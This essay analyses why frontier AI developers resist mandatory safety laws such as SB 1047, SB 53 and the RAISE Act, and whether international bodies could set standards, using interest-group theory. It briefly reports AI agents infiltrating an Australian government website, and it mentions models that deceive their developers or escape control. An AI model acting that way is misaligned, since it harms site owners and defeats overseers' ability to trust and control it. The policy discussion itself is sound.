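# Why AI developers resist mandatory safety standards, and whether international bodies can set them instead

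## What mandatory AI safety standards are and who decides on them

A mandatory AI safety standard is a requirement, backed by legal penalties, on how a company tests, secures, documents or releases an AI system. Such standards mainly concern frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For years, any precautions these companies took against severe risks were voluntary. Such risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The European Union made some of these precautions mandatory in 2024, followed by California and New York in 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The US Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026.

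Developers fought some of these laws, got others softened and occasionally asked for one. People disagree about why, and some would rather leave the standards entirely to an international body. The argument is hard to follow without some distinctions, because "regulation" can mean anything from a duty to publish a document to a ban on releasing a model.

### Four degrees of obligation

The weakest obligation is a company's own safety policy. In a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Each policy describes how the company plans to manage risks as its models improve. The company writes the policy, can change it and judges its own compliance.

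In May 2024, 20 AI companies publicly signed the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to publish a safety framework. A company that breaks this promise may lose some reputation, but no court will enforce the promise. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, cites one outside tracker of the Seoul promises that gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

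California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the usual example of a legal duty to disclose. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework on ten subjects, such as how it defines dangerous capabilities and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Each new model also needs a report summarizing the risk assessments. In the statute, the legislature explains that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

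SB 53 goes one step beyond disclosure by requiring a developer to comply with the framework it publishes. But the developer writes that framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that promised little on each of the ten subjects would therefore be required to do little.

When the law requires a company to meet a standard or pass an audit before release, someone else decides how safe the product must be, and the company cannot release it until it reaches that level. For example, an American manufacturer cannot put a new airliner design into passenger service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. California, New York and Illinois require no such approval for frontier models. The EU AI Act comes closer, because developers of the largest models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and secure the models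 regardless of their own policies. But as CSIS notes, these duties are broadly worded, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail.

### What a standard can require

Most frameworks start with testing. The developer checks whether a model has a dangerous capability and compares the result with a threshold it set beforehand. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards. CSIS found that all nine frameworks include risk assessment and mitigation, a written safety protocol, and publication of that protocol.

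Security mostly means guarding the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring.

Developers must report incidents to the government within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. In California and Illinois, it covers theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophe, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that demonstrably raises catastrophic risk. It may well not cover an AI agent that breaks into a website without physically hurting anyone. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026)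 reports that OpenAI agents infiltrated an Australian government health website in 2026, and that the official review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents that AI agents cause.

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers, which give an independent party access to a company's records. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an auditor every year from January 2028 and publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor checks compliance with the statute, much of which depends on whether the developer follows its own framework, and developers do not have to pass the audit before releasing a model.

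Withholding release is the strongest and rarest power. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, and CSIS found that none of the newer state bills kept the idea. A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress includes a narrower version. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. The federal government already has a less precise alternative in export controls. In June 2026 it used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from two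 Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate most of this list, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". The plan does not yet have a start date or thresholds, and the announced duties do not include withholding a model from release.

### Whom the rules bind, and who else has a stake

Laws usually identify frontier developers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* compares measuring it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Every developer above that threshold must publish basic model reports and report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual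 revenue must meet the requirements for the full framework and, in Illinois, the audit. The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is ten times lower, at 10^25, and its AI Office can add smaller models individually.

Very few companies have trained models above the American threshold. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, CSIS counts three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and around fifteen more above the European threshold. The real number is probably higher, since developers seldom publish their training compute. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that must register with New York by 1 January 2027. A company could not avoid the New York law by moving its headquarters, because the law covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state.

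Plenty of others have something to gain or lose:

- Investors lose revenue when a release slips, and could lose far more if a model caused a disaster.
- Chip and cloud firms sell the computing power. SB 1047 would have bound them directly, by making operators of large computing clusters check who their customers were.
- Start-ups mostly fall below the thresholds, but many build on frontier models, and some hope to train one.
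- Publishers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights. They cannot recall copies, so a duty to shut down every copy is one they could not meet. Compute thresholds may also miss them: the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of its R1 model at only about $6 million, though the work leading up to it seems to have cost much more.
- Business users do not become covered developers by buying an ordinary AI application, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out. They may still see the developers' new duties turn up in their contracts.

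The public has little part in drafting these laws, though it would suffer the catastrophes they define. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question does not separate model safety from electricity bills and local building disputes, so it is weak evidence of demand for safety standards in particular.

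### Where the rules come from

US states have acted first, and in practice their laws apply to the whole industry because no frontier developer wants to stay out of California or New York.

Only Congress can pass a federal statute. The White House and federal agencies have so far relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive framework invites companies to give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has evaluation agreements with five developers. Tam's *United States* also classes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as voluntary.

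Federal law can also override state rules, which is called preemption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can reserve a whole subject for itself. A federal standard can be a ceiling, which blocks stricter state rules, or a floor, which allows them. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, a ceiling would override New York's 72-hour deadline, while a floor would leave it in place and displace only laxer state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, was originally close to a ceiling because it would have barred new state duties in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, proposed turning that clause into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

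The executive branch's power to preempt state AI laws without Congress is in dispute. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a statement that federal rules already override some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

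The European Union legislates for all 27 member states, and its AI Act applies to any company that offers models there, wherever the company is based. Much of the technical detail in European product law comes from standards bodies. These are membership organisations, usually private, in which experts, many of them company employees, agree on technical specifications. The best known worldwide is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Standards bodies cannot fine anyone, but their documents gain force when a law refers to them. EU law does this with harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. SB 53 relies on standards much more loosely, requiring developers only to describe how they incorporate national and international ones.

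Treaties are the most indirect way to set mandatory standards. A treaty binds the governments that join it, and it normally affects a company only after the company's own government has written the treaty's terms into domestic law.

### Delegation

Governments delegate when they grant limited authority to another body. Under a 1944 treaty, they delegated the writing of common aviation standards to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency. These standards cover matters such as pilot licences and the airworthiness of aircraft. A government that does not follow a standard has to notify ICAO of the difference. ICAO also audits how well governments supervise their own aviation industries. It cannot fine an airline or ground a plane, but national regulators such as the FAA can.

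Governments therefore handed over much of the rule-writing, part of the monitoring and almost none of the enforcement. Because these powers are separate, a proposal for an international AI body needs to specify which of them the body would hold. If it only wrote standards, developers would face the same national regulators as before, or no regulator at all.

Governments can also delegate authority to private parties. The FAA lets employees of aircraft makers carry out some certification work on its behalf. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of work in California, where companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify the claims. In Illinois, auditors whom the developers choose and pay will do much of the checking, though both states keep the power to punish.

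### Where the positions divide

Developers may oppose all binding rules, or only those they consider costly or badly aimed. Anthropic's draft bill is evidence against the view that they reject all of them, though a sceptic could point out that it would also override some state laws.

People also disagree about how much developers' political resources decide the outcome. California's legislators dropped mandatory audits from SB 53 and raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million "to address opposition concerns", according to a California Assembly analysis. They still passed the law, and Illinois then passed one that includes audits.

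The remaining dispute is whether an international body would bind developers at all. ICAO's standards bind airlines because national regulators are willing to ground their planes. An AI body would need governments, above all those of the United States and China, to be willing to take equivalent action against their own leading companies.

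## The developers' case against mandatory rules

The best record of the developers' objections is the correspondence over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI, Meta, Google, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and many trade associations wrote to California politicians to criticise it. Anthropic offered to support it if legislators made certain changes.

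The letters are two years old, and OpenAI in particular has since dropped or reversed several of its arguments. The letters also mix complaints about one bill's wording with objections that would apply to almost any binding rule. Better drafting can address the complaints about wording, but not always the broader objections.

### Voluntary policies already do the work

In 2024 developers could point to the voluntary safety commitments that leading companies had made to the White House the year before. OpenAI (2024) described these as a framework for standardising safety work across the industry. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for thirteen business groups, said its members had backed the commitments and would support something similar in California. The advantage of relying on voluntary commitments is speed, because developers can rewrite their own policies as soon as they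 find a fault.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, answered that a company's policy lasts only as long as its management supports it. "We don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years," he told legislators, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Nor did anyone know what profit pressures those people would face. The California Assembly analysis of the bill quotes an open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Even Anthropic (2024), which had published the industry's first such policy, did not believe that private companies had adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks.

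OpenAI has dropped this argument. In September 2026, its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national rules because AI that speeds up AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He still wants labs to agree on standards among themselves, but in addition to federal law. The objection is now only a reason to build the law around policies that companies already have, as California did with SB 53.

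### The science of testing is immature

To enforce a safety standard, a regulator has to know which tests predict harm. If nobody knows, the law will probably require the wrong ones, and developers will spend their effort passing them. Meta complained in June 2024 that California's bill SB 1047 was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The software industry association SIIA (2024) wrote that the measurement science was still in its infancy. Two California Democrats in Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), also called AI safety an unsolved technical challenge and said the bill lacked a basis in evidence.

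Anthropic's version of the argument was the most persuasive because it drew on experience. The company's leaders had spent months drafting their own safety policy, but their first attempt to apply it to a product launch exposed many ambiguities. A new state agency that had never built a frontier model could easily do worse, and might lock the industry into poor practices.

Anthropic proposed deterrence as an alternative. The state would require each developer to publish a safety plan and be truthful about whether it followed the plan, but would let the developer decide what the plan contained. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. This would give developers a reason to find out which safety measures work, without legislators having to specify them first.

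This means waiting for a disaster, which in both Anthropic's letter and the bill meant mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The threat of a lawsuit deters a company less when the damage could exceed everything it owns. Anthropic also said that companies sceptical of catastrophic risk could skip precautions "at their own peril", but other people would suffer most of the harm.

Waiting for better science is also risky. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in the California Assembly analysis of SB 53, warns that early measures may turn out to be useless, but that if capabilities jump suddenly, a government that waited for stronger evidence may be too late to act.

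Some rules would also help produce the missing evidence. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that the main job of frontier regulation for now is arguably to help the public and the government understand the risks. A developer can report what it tested and what it found before anyone agrees on the best test. The immaturity of the science is therefore a good argument against a statute that names a test or sets a pass mark, but a weak one against SB 53.

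OpenAI now asks Congress for common testing requirements and independent assessments, so it evidently thinks the science is good enough for those. But in the working paper *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, doubts that formal safety tests could work as a condition of release, because the risks are too broad, people use models in too many ways, and the technology changes too fast. A careful statute could let an agency update its tests every few months, but it could not create tests that do not yet exist.

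### Uses, models or companies

NetChoice (2024), a trade association writing with seven other groups, argued that no amendment could fix SB 1047 because it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. On this view, a model is a general-purpose tool, and the law should punish whoever does harm with it. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out that federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. NetChoice added that nobody had ever used such a model to cause mass casualties. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* likewise asked legislators to focus on high-risk applications.

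Criminal law mostly acts after an attack, and only on people the police can reach. It also requires a guilty user. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a model that learns to deceive people will probably do so during training, and its users would have little chance of noticing. In some cases the user would be the victim.

OpenAI has since asked for a rule that a law regulating only how models are used could not include. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI urged California to add requirements to SB 53. According to Lehane, one rule it has advocated there would require a developer to notify any organisation whose security its model breaches during development or evaluation. The developer may not have released the model by then, so there may be no customer to regulate.

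A law that regulates uses of AI is not necessarily less burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required businesses to write impact assessments and risk plans for AI systems that materially affected decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and the like. The bill defined "decision" so loosely that a company advertising a job on social media might have needed both documents, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

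The use-based approach makes most sense for ordinary harms such as discrimination in hiring, where the business using the system makes the important choices. Even Andreessen Horowitz no longer wants to regulate only uses. Its later roadmap for federal legislation puts punishing harmful uses first, but also includes a national standard for model transparency and protection against catastrophic cyber risks.

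Regulating models raises its own problem of defining which ones the law covers. SB 1047 used training compute, and legislators later added the cost test. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that does better when it uses more computation to answer a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training compute almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Training compute still helps regulators estimate capability, but less than it did when legislators first chose it.

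It is also getting harder to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list some of the questions a regulator would have to settle:

- Does the total include the computation a developer used to generate artificial training data?
- If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, does the repeated work count twice?
- If a model keeps learning after release, does all its later use count as training?
- If a covered model helps design a more efficient one, does the law cover the new model too?

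These questions can all be answered, but two states with the same threshold in their statutes could answer them differently, so the law could cover a model in one state and not in the other. Covering models with proven dangerous abilities instead would be worse, since a developer could stay outside the law by not looking for those abilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. Their sample statute applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and a legislature could count spending on computing power instead. Once a company meets the test, the law can cover everything it does that creates frontier risk, including how it trains and releases models, guards algorithmic secrets, screens its staff and uses unreleased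 models internally.

They compare this to finance. Regulators supervise a bank as an institution because its products change quickly and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators can examine one medicine at a time because a medicine stays much the same after it leaves the factory. An AI developer looks more like the bank. If the law covers the developer rather than each model, officials don't have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one. The developer could report regularly on the capabilities and dangers it had found, and again before any decision likely to raise capabilities substantially.

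This is a middle course only on whom the law covers. It leaves open how strict the law should be, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say they might disagree with each other about that. The law could require only disclosure, or it could go as far as the licences and constant inspections that nuclear plants face. In between, it might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions.

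A developer might try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and with so few frontier developers, such evasion would be easy to spot. Small developers are a harder problem. If cheap models became good enough to help someone make a biological weapon, a law aimed at the biggest spenders would miss many of the companies making them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. A spending threshold would at least cover a rich laboratory that trained a dangerous model cheaply, which a compute threshold might not.

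The revenue test in the existing state laws is a partial solution, but revenue is an odd choice because a laboratory that raised billions and sold nothing would escape the heavier duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover such a laboratory.

### Start-ups and open-weight models

Start-ups were prominent in the 2024 letters, although SB 1047's drafters had tried to exclude them. Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million threshold largely meaningless because many AI start-ups had raised more than that. But the threshold applied to the cost of training a single model, not to the amount a company had raised. The firm also said that three existing models exceeded the bill's limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. That limit applied to the computation used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered, and the bill covered none of the three.

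The firm's argument about the future was stronger. It cited an estimate that the compute used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year, and noted that American export controls in the 1990s set the threshold for a supercomputer so low that a modern phone would meet it. A fixed compute threshold will therefore cover more companies every year unless someone keeps raising it. Adding a test of company size largely solves this. OpenAI still asks for small developers to be exempted, as in Lehane's (2025) letter to Newsom, although the state laws already exempt them from the most expensive duties.

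However, a law can hurt start-ups that it doesn't apply to. Many start-ups build on open-weight models that larger companies have given away. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren warned that the original developers would stop releasing these models if they were held responsible for every later misuse.

Companies are still making the case for open-weight models. In July 2026 Microsoft, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and others signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. By August, 235 companies had signed, including OpenAI, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The signatories argue that outsiders can inspect open models for weaknesses, that defenders need tools as good as the attackers' and that customers should not depend on a handful of suppliers.

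The signatories also concede that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. That is a good reason to drop any duty to recall or monitor copies, but an equally good reason to test a model carefully before release, since the developer can't withdraw it afterwards. Lehane says frontier rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and points out that most open models don't compete at the frontier.

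A law that lets officials block the release of dangerous models can't leave open-weight models alone, although a disclosure law can. If tests showed that an open-weight model gave real help with a biological weapon, a government would have to either let the developer publish it or prevent its publication, however the law was worded.

### Liability for what others do

The California Chamber of Commerce compared SB 1047 to making engine designers guarantee that nobody would build a dangerous car around their engine, then holding them automatically liable if someone did. The Chamber imagined a third party retraining a model on data about chemical or nuclear weapons that the developer had never used. It asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer couldn't rule this out.

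Anthropic used a similar comparison to reach a different conclusion. It argued that if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, a court should not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent it. An AI developer, however, can train a model to refuse. Anthropic thought this gave developers a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

The engine comparison also misdescribes the bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that the final version let the attorney general seek damages when a developer caused a catastrophe by failing to meet its duties, including the duty to take reasonable care. A developer that had taken reasonable care would not have been automatically liable. Still, "reasonable" is vague for a technology with few settled practices, and a cautious company might well keep a model private rather than risk a jury's interpretation.

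A clearer statute could specify who is responsible for which harms. In a letter on the bill, the software organisation Mozilla (2024) wanted responsibility to depend on each party's ability to cause or reduce the harm. The original developer would then be responsible for dangers it could have tested for, and the person who added the weapons data would be responsible for that addition. The AI Alliance wanted developers to have no obligation where they keep no control at all.

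The liability objection does not apply to rules about the developer's own conduct. The penalties in SB 53, for example, do not depend on what anyone else has done with the model.

### Different rules in every state

A developer that sells in every state has to comply with each state's laws, so fifty different laws could mean fifty sets of reports. OpenAI argued in 2024 that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI because it employs the experts on biological and nuclear weapons. It said that if states competed for the few people who understand these risks, the expertise would be spread too thinly. OpenAI (2025) warned that the roughly 1,000 AI bills then moving through state legislatures could create a patchwork of laws.

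Lehane's 2025 letter to Newsom proposed that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a blog post by nomadsvagabonds, called this regulatory arbitrage, a way for developers to choose the most convenient rulebook. The federal route does look too generous. Under OpenAI's own agreement, the government was to evaluate capabilities relevant to national security, and an agreement like that need not oblige a company to publish anything.

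In 2024 Wiener defended state action by saying he had no confidence Congress would act. More than two years later, Congress still hadn't passed a comparable law. California, New York and Illinois have copied one another's laws closely enough that a developer can satisfy all three by following the strictest version of each rule.

OpenAI now presents states copying each other's laws as a solution. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) calls this "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard that Congress can adopt. He still warns against extra provisions and against states reviewing national security risks. By September, though, he had endorsed four more California bills, including two on independent assessors and AI auditors, and had added that harmonisation did not mean freezing the rules.

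The patchwork argument therefore supports a single national rule, whether strict or lenient. The same is true of Andreessen Horowitz's claim that SB 1047 unconstitutionally burdened trade between states, because the Constitution limits how California can affect interstate commerce but gives Congress the power to regulate that commerce.

### Foreign rivals

Some developers applied the competition argument to California alone. Google wrote that SB 1047 would make the state one of the least favourable places in the world to develop AI, and OpenAI predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave. Wiener replied that opponents had predicted the same exodus over California's 2018 privacy law and that it had not happened.

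The international version of this argument is more serious. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that Chinese companies were rapidly catching up with the best American models, making it the worst time to add burdens. The California Chamber of Commerce expected countries with laxer rules to take the lead, and SIIA thought users would turn to foreign models that were less safe. If they were right, a safety law could make the world's AI more dangerous. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that foreign open-source models would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed, but Newsom vetoed it, so the prediction could not be tested.

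Koonin argues that an agreement with the rival might not help, because governments tend to keep international promises while doing so is easy and break them when it becomes a burden. The military power that advanced AI brings would make breaking this promise especially tempting. Outsiders could see whether a democracy was complying, but could not easily check a secretive authoritarian state. He concludes that rules which slow Western developers without slowing the others amount to "strategic abdication".

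Koonin would still require every frontier lab operating in the United States to keep detailed records of its models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to give a government body confidential access to them. That is more than the federal government required in 2026. He opposes requiring approval before release, and rejects the idea that domestic rules can control what happens abroad.

The strength of the argument about competition with China depends on how much a given rule would slow developers down. Anthropic had applied its own safety policy to two major product launches by July 2024, and called the burden reasonable for any company able to spend $100 million training a model. Publishing such a policy and reporting incidents can hardly decide a race with China, though holding back a finished model for six months might.

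Foreign companies are also less free of regulation than the argument implies, since a Chinese firm with European customers has the same duties under the EU AI Act as an American one. But Lehane doubted in 2025 that Chinese companies would obey American state laws, and borders do little to stop people from downloading open weights.

Lehane still treats American leadership as a goal, but he now calls strong safeguards part of the infrastructure for keeping it. He also wants compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop, even if they slow progress. Until other governments accept such standards, a national power to withhold a dangerous model can only delay the danger. If the United States withholds a model and a Chinese laboratory releases an equivalent three months later, hospitals and power companies will have had three months to repair the weaknesses that the model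 would have helped attackers find, which may still be enough.

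## The interest-group explanation: costs fall on few, benefits on many

A developer can sincerely believe its objections to a safety law and still raise them mainly because the law would cost it money. Interest-group theory, which economists and political scientists have developed since the 1960s, explains support for and opposition to a rule by who would pay for it and who would gain, rather than by the arguments each side makes. A few companies bear most of the cost of AI safety standards, while millions of people each become slightly safer, a pattern known as concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. The theory predicts that the companies will usually fight harder than the public, even if the public would gain more than the companies would lose.

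### Why five companies organise more easily than a country

In 1965 the American economist Mancur Olson explained why people with a common interest often don't act on it, though economists used to assume they would tend to. *Collective action* (Olson 2008), a later summary, gives the example of farmers who would all profit from a tariff on imports. Each farmer gets the higher price whether or not he paid dues to the organisation that lobbied for the tariff, and his dues alone would almost certainly not decide the outcome, so a self-interested farmer keeps his money. If most farmers do the same, nobody lobbies and they all lose, which is known as a collective action problem.

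Olson also worked out when one member of a group will act anyway. Let V be the value of the goal to the whole group, F the fraction of that value that one member receives, and C the cost of achieving the goal. The member gains F × V, so acting alone is worthwhile if

F × V > C

In a group of ten identical members, F, each member's share of the group's benefit, is a tenth. In a group of a million, it is a millionth, and hardly any goal is valuable enough to make up for so small a share.

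Suppose a safety law would cost each of five developers $1 billion and reduce the risk of a disaster, and that this reduction is worth $100 to each of 130 million households. The developers would lose $5 billion in total and the households would gain $13 billion, so the country would be $8 billion better off. Suppose also that a decisive lobbying campaign would cost either side $50 million.

For one developer, F is a fifth and V is the $5 billion that the five would save together by stopping the law. Its share is $1 billion, twenty times the cost of the campaign. It would make sense for the developer to pay for the whole campaign alone even if the campaign reduced the law's chance of passing by only six percentage points.

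A household whose share is $100 will not spend $50 million, but it might consider giving $20. If every dollar improved the law's chances equally, $20 would raise them by 0.00004 percentage points, giving the household an expected return of 0.004 cents. Yet together the households could fund the campaign by giving less than 40 cents each.

Small groups also find it easier to bargain. If one of two large firms stops paying for a joint campaign, the other will notice and can threaten to stop as well, whereas nobody notices when one household in 130 million does nothing.

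Large groups can organise if they have what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments that depend on whether a member contributes. Some unions make membership a condition of employment, and medical associations offer members journals, insurance and referrals. But established and well-paid groups have the best access to these incentives. Olson knew of no major country where most consumers belonged to an organisation that worked mainly for consumers.

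Members of a group may also have very different amounts at stake. If one developer would lose $3 billion and the other four $500 million each, the largest has the strongest reason to pay for the campaign, and the others can then benefit without paying. The public can benefit in the same way, because a rich donor who cares enough about AI risk can satisfy Olson's condition alone and campaign on behalf of everyone else.

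Olson's conclusion about group size also depends on how quickly the cost of lobbying rises with effort. Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, show that larger groups do better if doubling a person's effort at least quadruples its cost to them. A little effort from each of a million people then costs far less in total than the same amount of effort from a few. If costs rise less steeply, a large group can still win when its members don't have to divide the benefit among themselves. Protection from a catastrophe is such a benefit, because one household's safety doesn't reduce its neighbour's.

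This is a serious challenge to Olson, but it works best when the first step takes almost no time or trouble. An ordinary household would have to learn that an AI bill exists and what is in it. That could easily take an evening, which many people would not give up for a tiny chance of affecting the result.

### What a safety law costs a developer

The $1 billion in the example is only a placeholder. What a developer would really lose depends on which duties the law contains:

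- A delayed release costs the sales that the model would have made in the meantime. Models also age quickly, so one that a developer holds back for six months may face better competitors when it comes out. The damage is smaller if the law delays every developer equally, because none of them loses customers to the others.
- Audits cost fees and staff time, and they give outsiders access to company secrets. Much of the expense is the same for a large developer as for a small one, so it takes a bigger share of the small developer's budget.
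- Disclosure is cheap as paperwork. The larger cost comes from what other people do with the documents. A competitor might learn something about the developer's methods, and a plaintiff's lawyer might use an old risk report to prove that the company knew about a danger.
- Liability costs nothing in most years and could bankrupt the company in one. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a court orders a developer to pay $50 billion. The average cost is $50 million a year. But a developer that owns only $20 billion can't pay more than that, so its own average loss is $20 million.

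Fines under SB 53 add little to a developer's costs, because even the smallest developer subject to the law's full duties takes in more than the maximum fine every day. A developer that fights a law like SB 53 hard is probably worried about something else, such as a stricter law that might follow.

Unsafe products cost a developer money too, so it would invest in some safety without any law. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how much. One developer sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

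c = a + b / n^β

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the penalty for an imperfect model's mistakes, n is the effective amount of safety training data, and β measures how quickly training reduces mistakes. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the extra cost.

In this model, the developer doesn't suffer directly from accidents. It invests in safety because the agencies will pay more for a safer product. But it negotiates a fee with each agency separately and receives only part of the value its training adds, while paying for all of it. It may therefore invest less in safety than would be best even for the industry itself. The agencies would pay for more if they acted together, but they can't do so when each negotiates separately. This is Olson's problem again, among businesses.

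A legal minimum on the safety of the developer's model can correct this. In Tsoy's economic model, a moderate minimum can lower the developer's profits while raising the agencies' profits by more. Business customers could therefore support a safety standard, and they would be much easier to organise than households. If the minimum is too strict, however, the developer may leave the market.

Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, focuses on a single developer and leaves out catastrophic risks. Catastrophes probably weaken the market incentive further. Many victims of an engineered pandemic would never have bought anything from the developer or its customers, so the price of the model would not reflect the harm to them.

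### What politicians get in return

Olson explains who will lobby, but not why politicians would listen. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler answered that political parties sell regulation and industries buy it, in exchange for votes and resources such as campaign contributions. He claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". A government can force people to do things, and an industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices.

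Voters seldom stop legislators from granting favours to industries, because it isn't worth their while to find out about them. To follow one bill, a voter has to study a subject that barely affects him, and his vote is very unlikely to change the result. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries can expect all ten to help elect a replacement, and she can't expect the people she saved a few dollars each to work as hard to keep her in office.

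Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so competed less with trucks. He found all three patterns. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in states' limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His other main test, on when states began to license barbers, dentists and similar occupations, gave results he called "not robust".

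Most AI safety laws don't look like favours that developers bought. Stigler recognised that some regulations burden an industry, such as special taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but he considered them exceptions. An essay published in ProMarket fifty years after Stigler's article describes overclaiming as perhaps the article's most notable weakness. Still, an industry with enough votes and money to obtain a law that helps it can use them to stop one that would hurt it. Large developers may also steer safety rules to their own advantage, which economists call regulatory capture, but that is a separate question.

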